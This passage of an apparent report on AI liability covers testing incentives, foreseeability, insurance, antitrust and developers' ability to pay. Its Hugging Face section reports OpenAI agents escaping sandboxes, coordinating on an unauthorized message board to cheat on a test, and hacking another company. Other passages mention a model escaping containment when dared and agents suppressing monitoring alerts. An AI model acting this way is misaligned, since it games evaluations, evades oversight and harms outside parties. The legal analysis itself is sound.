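Common liability affects only developers that courts can reach. An American court may hear a claim against a foreign company that does business in the United States, but the victim may struggle to collect if the company keeps its money elsewhere. Courts in other countries may also apply more lenient rules. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a claim by a man whose AI app had given him a wrong campus address and promised to pay him if it was mistaken. Sixth Tone reported that the court said strict liability for what AI systems generate could hinder innovation. According to the lawyer Ivy Liang, neither side appealed, and Chinese courts now require proof of fault in such cases. The ruling concerned wrong information that caused no proven loss, so a Chinese court might treat an AI system that damaged a power grid differently.

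If American developers test for an extra month and foreign ones do not, some customers may buy the foreign system, and the delay then prevents less harm than it seems to. Lancieri's *AI regulation* describes how companies may comply with a country's rules, evade them or leave the country, and how governments may loosen their rules to attract companies. Liability for harm inside a country gives a developer less reason to move, because a developer that moves its engineers abroad is still liable to customers and strangers where it sells.

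How much weight foreign competition deserves is disputed. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that the United States and China are not in a real AI race and that the supposed race is not worth running. A company might still lose many customers because of a month's delay, even if the delay did not affect the balance between the two countries.

Anyone can download the numbers that make up an open-weight model, then run the model and change it. The developer can't recall the copies or be sure that users will install a repair, so it has more reason to test the model before releasing it. But the person who removes the safeguards may be anonymous or unable to pay damages, and Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the cases that strain the scope of product liability. If a company delays its paid system, it may lose customers to a free model that nobody takes responsibility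 for. That gives the company a reason not to delay, and it can leave people harmed by the free model with nobody to sue.

### What a developer can learn by waiting

Laboratory tests miss some harms, and whether waiting helps with those depends on how people will eventually discover them. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that time reveals them, however few people use the technology. Their model describes an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, from an old technology to a faster-growing new one that may lead to a disaster. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that the new technology is disastrous. If that chance starts at 20 percent, and a disastrous technology would take 20 years on average to cause a disaster, the chance falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without one.

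In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, half the sectors using a new technology cannot switch back after a disaster, so it is worth adopting the technology gradually. With the numbers they choose, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent. Faster growth calls for slower adoption because the damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. Companies that would pay for only part of the damage adopt too early, and the most harmful uses may come first. Charging each sector for the damage it would otherwise not pay for restores the best timing in the model.

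Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that a harm comes to light only when people use the technology. Suppose a system would bring $1 billion of benefits a year and has a 30 percent chance of also causing $4 billion of harm a year. Releasing it for one year loses $200 million on average, but the developer then learns whether the system is harmful. If it is, the developer withdraws it, and if it is not, the second year brings $1 billion. Over the two years, release gains $500 million on average. Waiting a year would gain nothing, because nobody would learn whether the system is harmful.

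If the developer could not withdraw the system, releasing it would lose $400 million over the two years. Whether delay is wise can therefore depend on whether the release can be undone. A developer can easily switch off a chatbot on its own servers, but not an open-weight model. Even when withdrawal is possible, it cannot undo a catastrophe that happened in the first week.

A release to a small group of users is a compromise between these positions. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models it as a beta test, in which the chance of learning about a harm rises quickly with the first few users and more slowly after that. With one plausible setting of the formula, releasing to 4 percent of the users needed to make learning certain gives a 20 percent chance of learning, and releasing to 25 percent gives a 50 percent chance. The expected harm to strangers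 grows in proportion to the number of users, so the developer learns the most per dollar of expected harm from the first users. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as an example.

Liability encourages a limited release, because fewer users mean lower expected damages. But Guerreiro and colleagues find that charging developers for harm does not produce the best amount of testing when regulators cannot observe developers' beliefs and developers are more optimistic than the public. They propose that a regulator first decide whether to require a limited release and then, after seeing the results, whether to allow a full one. An earlier version of the work by Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2023) found that compulsory testing combined with liability could reach the best outcome when tests were cheap. Both versions depend on the limited release being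 informative, but a defect that causes one disaster in a million uses could easily go undetected.

### One person's guesses about compulsory insurance

Liability could also slow development if the law required AI companies to insure against catastrophe before doing risky research. The blogger Peter McCluskey considered what might happen if an international agreement required the most ambitious AI companies to carry insurance for something like $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. The insurance would cover accidents with AGI that rapidly became powerful, where AGI means AI about as capable as people across most kinds of work. McCluskey offered the probabilities below as vague intuitions.

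| Scenario | Probability | What happens |
|---|---:|---|
| Leaky ban | 55% | Companies postpone risky training, but some startups slip past the rules. Safety researchers gain one to five years, and more reckless developers may build AGI. |
| Full speed ahead | 20% | The requirement has little effect. |
| Goldilocks | 10% | AGI arrives a year or two later, and companies do more safety research. |
| Oligopoly | 10% | Only a handful of companies can afford the insurance. Safety improves slightly, and power becomes more concentrated. |
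| Permanent ban | 5% | Insurers are reluctant to write policies, and governments manage to stop uninsured research. |

In the Goldilocks scenario, insurers at first want more than $10 billion for a policy. A year later they sell one for $5 billion, and six months after that, several for $3 billion. The falling price gives companies a reason to wait and become safer in the meantime.

McCluskey gave the whole scheme only a 5 percent chance of producing an important safety benefit, but thought even that was a lot given how dangerous the situation looked. In the most likely scenario, a delay would give safety researchers time but might not help, because careful companies would wait while careless ones carried on. McCluskey had no comparable law from which to estimate the probabilities, so the guesses are useful mainly for distinguishing these outcomes.

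### Small aircraft and childhood vaccines

The small-aircraft industry, which many people think liability nearly destroyed, partly inspired McCluskey's permanent ban. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 planes for private and business flying in 1978 and 928 in 1994, according to the General Aviation Manufacturers Association. Cessna, one of the largest, stopped making piston-engine planes in 1986. The industry's liability costs per plane shipped rose from about $1,600 in 1976 to about $140,000 in 1986. Manufacturers could be sued over planes they had built decades earlier, so their liability costs stayed high as sales fell.

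Congress responded with the General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994, which barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over planes and parts more than 18 years old. People injured on the ground kept their right to sue. Cessna went back to making small planes, but the industry's shipments of 2,816 aircraft in 2000 were still less than a sixth of the 1978 figure.

The timing suggests that liability was only part of the cause. About nine-tenths of the fall in shipments had happened by 1983, amid recession, high interest rates and expensive fuel. Buyers could also choose from many used planes. Liability better explains why sales kept falling after the economy recovered, and why Cessna returned once the law changed.

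Flying probably did not become safer as a result, since owners kept flying old planes. Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to test their argument that compensation makes owners less careful. They found that planes were less likely to have accidents after their manufacturers became exempt from suits.

Makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus faced a similar rise in lawsuits. The US Supreme Court recounted in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011) that two of the three domestic manufacturers withdrew. The third, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales. When Lederle had production problems in 1984, the country ran short of the vaccine, and health officials advised doctors to postpone some booster doses.

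In 1986 Congress passed the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act. It created a program, funded by a tax on vaccines, that compensates people for certain injuries without requiring them to prove negligence. Claimants have to go through the program before they can sue a manufacturer.

Here too, liability was only one cause. Production problems set off the 1984 shortage, and vaccines brought in little profit compared with other drugs. In 2001, long after the program began, the United States ran short of tetanus vaccines again when Wyeth stopped making them. Many of the lawsuits blamed the vaccine for permanent brain damage, but later research found little evidence that it was the cause.

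Safety probably suffered while manufacturers were leaving, because the shortage left some children less protected against whooping cough. Withdrawing a product makes people safer only if the product does more harm than good, and this vaccine prevented far more illness than it caused. Withdrawing an AI system that finds dangerous software flaws before criminals do might also make people less safe, but withdrawing an agent that breaks into strangers' computers to collect debts would not.

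Both industries also had much less profit to cover claims than the AI developer in the testing example. Lederle feared claims worth 200 years of sales, while the developer expects to spend less than six weeks of profit on testing and damages. The same liability could still drive a small AI company, or a supplier that earns little from AI, out of the market. Gans cites Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting on medical implants fell by 35 percent after a possible extension of product liability.

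Chen and Hua (*The Economic Journal*, 2026) show that, for ordinary losses, making AI companies pay damages that exceed the actual harm can benefit society even when it discourages research and development, because it reduces excessive autonomy in AI systems. For extreme risks, they find that regulation can do better than liability.

### A lawsuit over slowing down together

Rivals could agree to slow down together to avoid losing customers to one another, but the agreement could itself make them liable. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Los Angeles Times). The subscribers accused the companies of violating antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain competition. They said a slowdown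 would make paid subscriptions less valuable, and asked to represent other subscribers across the country.

Much of the case rests on public statements by the companies' leaders. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, about the competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

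The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, because rivals who independently make the same choice do not violate this part of the law. Publicly supporting an idea may not be enough to prove one. But federal law lets plaintiffs who win recover three times their losses, so even a weak case could make a company's lawyers nervous about safety talks with its rivals.

According to Huamani, the plaintiffs do not object to a company deciding by itself to slow down for safety. In the testing example, doing so costs $80 million a week. An enforceable agreement to test together could bring the cost back to $50 million and make the test worthwhile, but it would also expose the companies to an antitrust claim.

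Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain safety conversations. Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption to start work, the Los Angeles Times reported. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would plausibly survive an antitrust challenge, but he would still write an explicit exemption into any law that made AI companies share liability. A law requiring every developer to run the same test would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to make an agreement with each other.

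## Which harm scenarios a developer can be blamed for not testing

American law mostly leaves AI developers to choose which harm scenarios to test for, and courts judge the choice only after an injury. If the debt-collection agent wipes the freight company's records and the company sues for negligence, the company has to convince the court that a careful developer would have foreseen such a break-in and tested for it, and that the test would have saved the records. If the developer is confident of winning on any of these points, the threat of a negligence suit gives it no reason to run the test.

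### How a fear becomes a legal duty

Courts generally don't make people pay for harm that nobody could have foreseen. The defendant doesn't have to have been able to predict every detail, as long as it should have expected harm of the same general kind. A lot therefore depends on how broadly the court describes the harm. AI companies have discussed for years whether an agent might break into someone else's computers. Probably none of them had considered an agent that guesses a freight company's password while chasing a debt and then deletes the order records. The freight company's lawyers would argue for the broad description and the developer's lawyers for the narrow one. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that foreseeability is a flexible concept, and that judges sometimes call an injury unforeseeable because they think it would be unfair to make the defendant pay.

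A developer can foresee far more harms than it has time to test for, so the court also asks what reasonable care required. Industry custom is evidence of reasonable care, but following it is not a complete defense. In 1932, Judge Hand ruled against the owners of tugs that had lost coal barges in a storm, because the tugs had no working radio receivers to pick up the storm warnings. Most tugs didn't carry one, but Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites the case to argue that voluntary AI safety standards already have some legal force. A court can treat such a standard as evidence of reasonable practice even if few companies follow it.

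The tug owners could have bought a cheap radio that was known to work, whereas an AI developer may be choosing among tests that take weeks and that nobody has shown to be reliable. This makes it harder for a victim to argue that a particular test was obviously worth running.

Unreliable tests also make causation hard to prove. The freight company must show that the missing test would more likely than not have prevented its loss. Suppose the test had an 80 percent chance of revealing the problem, the developer had a 90 percent chance of acting on the result, and the repair had a 60 percent chance of working. The test would then have had about a 43 percent chance of saving the records (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.6). A court that applied the rule strictly would find for the developer in every such case, even though the test would have prevented about 43 of every 100 losses. If the repair had a 75 percent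 chance of working, the figure would be 54 percent and the developer would owe the whole loss. Juries rarely work with such numbers, but the example shows how a developer could escape liability because the available safety methods are poor.

When a criminal uses an AI system to cause harm, the developer can argue that the criminal's act, not its own carelessness, was the legal cause. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that this defense generally works only if the misuse was unforeseeable. But states differ, and some courts have protected gun manufacturers even from suits over foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such suits would be bad for society. A developer may therefore feel less legal pressure to test whether its system would help a criminal write a computer worm than whether it would attack someone unprompted.

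### When a company can no longer call a harm unforeseeable

Public warnings make it harder to call a harm unforeseeable, and AI companies have issued many of them. California's attorney general pointed out that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade before its agents carried one out, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Test results also make it harder to call a harm unforeseeable. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* recounts that an early version of Anthropic's Mythos escaped a closed-off computer system in April 2026 after a researcher dared it to try. The Decoder reported that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

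Lawyers and legislators have described the scenario too. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a company whose researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm, which then escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. They thought the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. In 2025, California's legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53), which defines catastrophic risk to include a cyberattack by an AI model that no human is meaningfully supervising.

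One company's incident can therefore raise the standard for every developer. In the weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and Meta said that their models had also hacked real systems during testing. A developer that released an agent in December 2026 without testing for break-ins would have trouble persuading a court that it couldn't have foreseen one. The engineers who want another month to test the debt-collection agent have a much stronger legal argument than they would have had a year earlier.

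Warnings are less useful for choosing which scenarios to test, because developers and researchers have published so many that almost any harm could look foreseeable after it happens. A court would still have to decide which tests were worth their cost, and developers have few court decisions to guide them.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED, it switched off the safety filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks, to measure their ability accurately. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated environments whose only connection to the internet was an internal service for fetching software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, got out, and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes they were looking for answers to the test there.

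METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had used an unauthorized message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to learn how the test's scoring worked. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation, so the findings don't settle whether OpenAI was careless.

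OpenAI published its own account of the breach in August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes two signs that the company had noticed beforehand. Around the end of May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

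California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he said, OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges a pattern. IBTimes UK reported that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly reported only 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. Losing control of an agent did not necessarily mean that it successfully attacked another company.

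OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. It said it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and briefed the attorney general's office several times. The reply helps OpenAI argue that its practices were no worse than its competitors', which matters if a court looks to industry custom. It helps much less with foreseeability, because a problem that every lab has identified is hard to call unforeseeable. But what OpenAI knew in June matters most, and the alerts are better evidence of that than a statement from November.

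A court judging OpenAI's care would also consider what else the company could have done. OpenAI later ran its automatic review system on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged many of the dangerous actions, CyberScoop reported. OpenAI also found that its models could be more than a hundred times less likely to compromise infrastructure under ChatGPT's normal settings. Those settings might have defeated the purpose of a test of the models' full hacking ability, but the review system could have monitored the test without changing it. If the system was ready to use in July, it would be an available precaution, like the tug owners' radio.

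Causation is less clear. Stopping the evaluation on June 27 might have prevented the break-in, but merely closing the message board might not have, because an agent set up a new one on July 8. OpenAI could also argue that Hugging Face was partly at fault, because the agents exploited two security flaws in its software. The provable loss may be small, because Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets.

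Hugging Face decided not to sue. In September, a nonprofit called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI, asking a court to stop the company's technology from entering other people's computers without permission. The group says that, as far as it knows, no AI agent has hacked it. The suit relies on a California law against intentionally accessing computers without authorization, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026). OpenAI says the suit has no merit. The court may have to decide whether a company acts intentionally when its AI agents do something it never asked them to do.

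California isn't suing for negligence either. It accuses OpenAI of unfair business practices, including misleading the public about safety, and of creating a public nuisance. Besides the injunction and penalties, it wants the company to give up any profits from its risky practices, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Still, Myrow's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (2026) identifies foreseeability and the need for more precautions as core questions in the case, and a victim suing for negligence would rely on much the same evidence. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the suit could also produce a fuller account of what happened, since each side can demand the other's documents. No court has ruled on the allegations, and a settlement could end that exchange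 early.

California Attorney General Bonta has said that companies must keep their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing and development as well as after release (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). A developer may therefore need to check that its test environment can contain a dangerous model before running the model there.

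### Tests that nobody runs yet

Suppose that in early 2026 a developer had thought of running thousands of agents together for a week, in a secure environment, to see whether they would cooperate to escape. The test would have cost $20 million and prevented $50 million of expected harm. Because no other company ran such a test and nobody knew how well it would work, a victim would have found it very hard to prove that skipping it was careless. Under negligence, then, the test might have reduced the developer's expected liability by almost nothing. Under strict liability, if the developer expected to pay for 60 percent of the harm, the test would have reduced its expected liability by $30 million.

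In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues for strict liability mainly because it gives companies a reason to look for new safety practices, while negligence law requires only well-established ones. New practices matter, in Weil's view, because nobody knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe, so the most valuable precautions may not have been invented yet.

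Weil seems to slightly understate what negligence law can do, since Hand's tugboat ruling shows that a court can require a precaution that most of an industry has neglected. But the precaution in that case, a radio, already existed, and courts are much less likely to blame a company for failing to invent a test.

Ramakrishnan worried that strict liability does not account for the benefits nobody pays the developer for. Weil answers that governments can subsidize those benefits with grants or prizes and still make developers pay for the harm. This reply works best if governments can tell which products deserve the money, and Weil concedes that people can reasonably dispute how well existing subsidies do this.

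In *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, whose abstract Robinette published, Mark Geistfeld objects that strict liability could leave the people it is meant to protect worse off. Many accident victims already have health insurance or other cover. If the company's liability insurance also pays for their injuries, customers pay twice to insure against the same loss, the second time through higher prices. If strict liability prevented $10 of injuries per customer each year but added $15 a year to the price of the product, customers would be safer but $5 a year worse off overall.

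Geistfeld's argument is strongest when the people hurt are customers with good health insurance. It is weaker for people who didn't buy the product, because they get the extra safety without paying the higher price. The freight company would also benefit more from strict liability if its own insurance didn't cover data that an AI agent had deleted.

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, would rather let companies and their customers divide most risks by contract. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball imagines AI systems negotiating a separate contract for each commercial use of an agent, with easier terms for a florist than for a hospital. The contract could include payments to injured bystanders, and in exchange the developer would be shielded from tort claims. But the bystanders wouldn't take part in the negotiations, so the freight company's protection would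 depend on a contract between the developer and the debt-collection firm, neither of which has much reason to be generous to it. Ball suggests that lawmakers could set minimum terms.

Ball also doubts that liability does much to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses. If so, even strict liability might lead developers to look for new tests for ordinary harms while neglecting the worst ones.

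### Why a developer might prefer not to know

If a developer tests for a harm and finds it, the results are evidence that the developer knew about it. The National Law Review advises companies to treat their safeguards, monitoring systems and testing procedures as future exhibits in court. California has already used OpenAI's research this way, citing in its complaint the company's disclosure that internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and its published finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

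Suppose an agent has a defect that will cause $100 million of harm unless the developer repairs it. If the developer never tests, victims have a 40 percent chance of proving that the developer was careless. If it tests, finds the defect and releases the agent anyway, the test report raises their chance to 80 percent.

| Cost of the repair | What a developer that tested does | What it expects to pay | What it would expect to pay if it hadn't tested |
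|---:|---|---:|---:|
| $30 million | Repairs the defect | $30 million | $40 million |
| $60 million | Repairs the defect | $60 million | $40 million |
| $90 million | Releases the agent anyway | $80 million | $40 million |

Each of these repairs is worth making because it costs less than the harm it prevents. But the developer gains from testing only if the repair is cheap. If it suspects that a repair would cost $60 million, it saves $20 million by not testing, even though it would make the repair if it knew about the defect. Developers are therefore most tempted to avoid testing for harms they don't know how to fix cheaply, which include much of what agents do wrong.

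Companies may also investigate and try to keep the results out of court. Attorney-client privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret, and a related rule protects material prepared for a lawsuit. After a cyberattack, companies often have their lawyers hire the outside investigators in the hope that these rules will cover the findings. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods studied the effects of this practice in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), drawing on interviews with more than sixty people, including lawyers, insurers and investigators.

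They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements, limited who inside the company could see the conclusions, and sometimes asked for no written report at all. A written list of weaknesses could help someone suing the company, but without one, its engineers had a harder time preventing the next attack and insurers learned less about which defenses worked.

An AI developer could handle a failed safety test the same way. OpenAI published a long technical report on the Hugging Face break-in and gave METR and Redwood about 1,300 records of what its agents had done, so fear of lawsuits didn't keep it completely silent. But according to CyberScoop's account in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and some redacted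 messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

### Ways to reward looking

Strict liability removes much of a developer's reason to stay ignorant of defects. If victims don't have to prove carelessness, the developer in the example might face the same 80 percent chance of paying whether it tested or not. Testing would then save it $50 million if the repair costs $30 million, and $20 million if the repair costs $60 million. Some reason to stay ignorant would remain, because a test report could still help victims prove that the defect caused their injury, or support a claim for punitive damages.

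A law could instead force developers to disclose what they find. But Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts that fewer companies investigate when they must reveal every result, so the law would have to require the investigation too. It would also have to cover systems that a company uses only internally. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of that attack.

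Lawmakers could also protect companies that test and publish. In one of Ball's proposals, an industry or public body would set best practices, and a company that met them would be largely safe from lawsuits. A company with a better idea could ignore them and accept the ordinary risk of liability. The protection would reward developers for running the listed tests but give them no reason to look for a harm scenario missing from the list, and negligence law is already weakest for new scenarios. Van der Merwe and colleagues advise legislatures to be careful about letting compliance with rules protect a company from tort claims.

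A narrower protection would stop victims from using a published test report to prove negligence, but the developer would still be liable if victims could prove it with other evidence. American courts already apply a similar rule to repairs. A victim generally can't use the fact that a company fixed a hazard after an accident to prove that it had been negligent, because lawmakers didn't want to discourage the fix. Extending this rule to test results would reduce the legal risk a developer takes on by learning of a danger. It would also deprive some victims of their best evidence, even against a company that found a serious danger and ignored it, so the law would need an exception for that case.

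### The law in December 2026

Lawmakers have tried several of these approaches, and many of their proposals have failed or are still waiting for a decision.

| Law or proposal | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Strict liability for defective products, including software and AI | Adopted; covers products sold after December 9, 2026 |
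| EU AI Liability Directive | Would have adapted national fault-based rules to AI | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| UK Law Commission proposal | Would bring software and AI under strict product liability | Consultation open until January 14, 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 1047 | Would have made developers of the largest models take reasonable care against catastrophe | Vetoed in 2024 |

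The European directive goes furthest toward strict liability. A person injured by an AI product will have to prove that it was defective and caused damage, but not that anyone was careless (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"*, 2026). Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, courts will be able to order the company to hand over evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise (Cutajar, *Defective By Design*, 2026). This makes hiding a bad test result risky, but a company that never ran the test has no result to hand over.

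The new EU Product Liability Directive lets a manufacturer escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Countries can remove this defense only under strict conditions, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). The defense depends on what anyone could have discovered, so a developer does not strengthen it by choosing not to look for defects.

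Only human beings can claim under the directive, so the freight company and Hugging Face could not, but a person might if an agent had deleted their family photos. The directive also covers only products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it probably doesn't cover an experimental model that escapes from a test.

Each EU country had to write the directive into its own law by December 9, 2026, and many were late. By June only Hungary had passed its law, while ten others had published drafts, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Ireland still had no published draft on December 4. Until a country passes its law, an injured person there generally can't use the directive to sue a private company.

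The AI Liability Directive would have filled some of the gaps. The European Commission withdrew it in the second half of 2025 amid worries about over-regulation, according to *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026).

California's SB 53 requires a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. When the developer releases a new model above a certain size, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, but it chooses which tests to run. The law gives victims no new right to sue and leaves their existing rights intact.

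In the first public dispute over the law, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only to models that can work autonomously for long periods, and that this model could not, Fortune (2026) reported. It also said that it had no definitive way to measure that ability and relied on substitute tests. A developer can thus avoid applying a safeguard if its tests fail to detect the ability that would trigger it.

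The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. Lawmakers had narrowed several of the categories to incidents that cause harm, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior. KQED concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the break-in, but this is debatable because OpenAI designed its evaluation to measure hacking, not deception.

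The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, down from $10 million in an earlier version of the bill, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. That penalty would hardly affect the developer deciding whether to run a four-week test that costs $205 million. A published framework may matter more in a negligence case, where a victim could point to a test the developer promised and then skipped.

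In 2025, US senators introduced bills to expand and to limit AI developers' liability. Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley's AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective ones. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some suits over errors that arise when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients. It would reward openness by requiring developers to publish information about how their models work and perform in order to qualify. But it would not affect the freight company's claim, because the freight company was not the debt-collection firm's client.

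## Harms larger than the developer can pay

A developer can lose every lawsuit over a catastrophe and still pay for only part of the harm. Courts can take a company's money and property, but they generally can't make its shareholders pay the rest. Victims bear whatever a judgment-proof company can't pay, so the company has too little reason to prevent its worst accidents.

### What a developer with $10 billion would do

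In the testing example, a strictly liable developer that expects to pay for all the harm spends $205 million on a four-week test because the test reduces its expected damages by $240 million.

Now suppose the developer has only $10 billion, including its insurance, while a defective system can cause $30 billion of harm. The developer can't pay more than $10 billion in damages, so its expected liability without the test is 2 percent × 50 percent × $10 billion, or $100 million. The test catches 80 percent of defects, which saves the developer $80 million. That is less than the test costs, so the developer skips it, although the test would prevent $240 million of expected harm. The developer would need about $25.6 billion of assets before the test was worth its cost, or $20.5 billion under negligence.

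If the developer already knows about the defect, it faces a 50 percent chance of losing its $10 billion, so it would still make a $1 billion repair.

But limited assets can make other precautions worthless to the developer. Suppose a monitoring system would stop the accident halfway, reducing the harm from $30 billion to $15 billion. It would prevent $150 million of expected harm, but the developer would go bankrupt either way and so would gain nothing from the system. For the same reason, the developer would lose no more in a $1 trillion accident than in a $10 billion one.

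Real disasters can be far larger than the one in the example. Friedman cites estimates that Hurricane Katrina caused $125 billion in damage and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion.

### How much AI companies could pay

Trout asked whether AI companies could pay an unexpected bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft clearly could, since each had hundreds of billions of dollars in net assets. Trout thought the same bill could easily bankrupt the startups. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $2 billion a year, and OpenAI had lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024. Either might have raised the money from investors, but investors might instead have withdrawn. xAI looked safer because Elon Musk, the world's richest person, was backing it.

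Some of these companies have since become much richer. Anthropic had $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025, so a $20 billion judgment would have taken nearly all of it (Business Today, *Anthropic IPO*, 2026). Six months later it had $131.7 billion (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, 2026). In November 2026 it raised another $107.3 billion by selling shares (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation*, 2026).

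SpaceX bought xAI in 2026, according to Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026). SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) shows $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September. But a parent company isn't automatically liable for a subsidiary's debts, so people harmed by an xAI system might not be able to reach all of that money.

OpenAI's position is less secure. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 but was on track to use it up by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, and in December it was still trying to close a $20 billion funding round, according to Dina's *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (2026). OpenAI could probably pay $20 billion in damages today, but a lawsuit over a system it releases today might take years, and the victims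 could collect only from what was left by then.

At the end of June, Anthropic had larger cash reserves than any company that isn't a bank, except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). But it has promised much of its money to others. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes about $450 billion over the next seven to ten years under cloud computing agreements, most of which it can't cancel.

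If Anthropic went bankrupt, accident victims would generally have to share its assets with other creditors who had no collateral. Suppose the victims claimed $100 billion, the cloud companies claimed the full $450 billion, and Anthropic had $131.7 billion left. If everyone received the same fraction of their claim, the victims would get about $24 billion. They would probably get more, because the cloud companies could reduce their claims by renting the computers to someone else.

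Smaller companies are much less able to pay for large harms. Trout put the French developer Mistral's annual revenue at about $30 million in 2025, and Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026.

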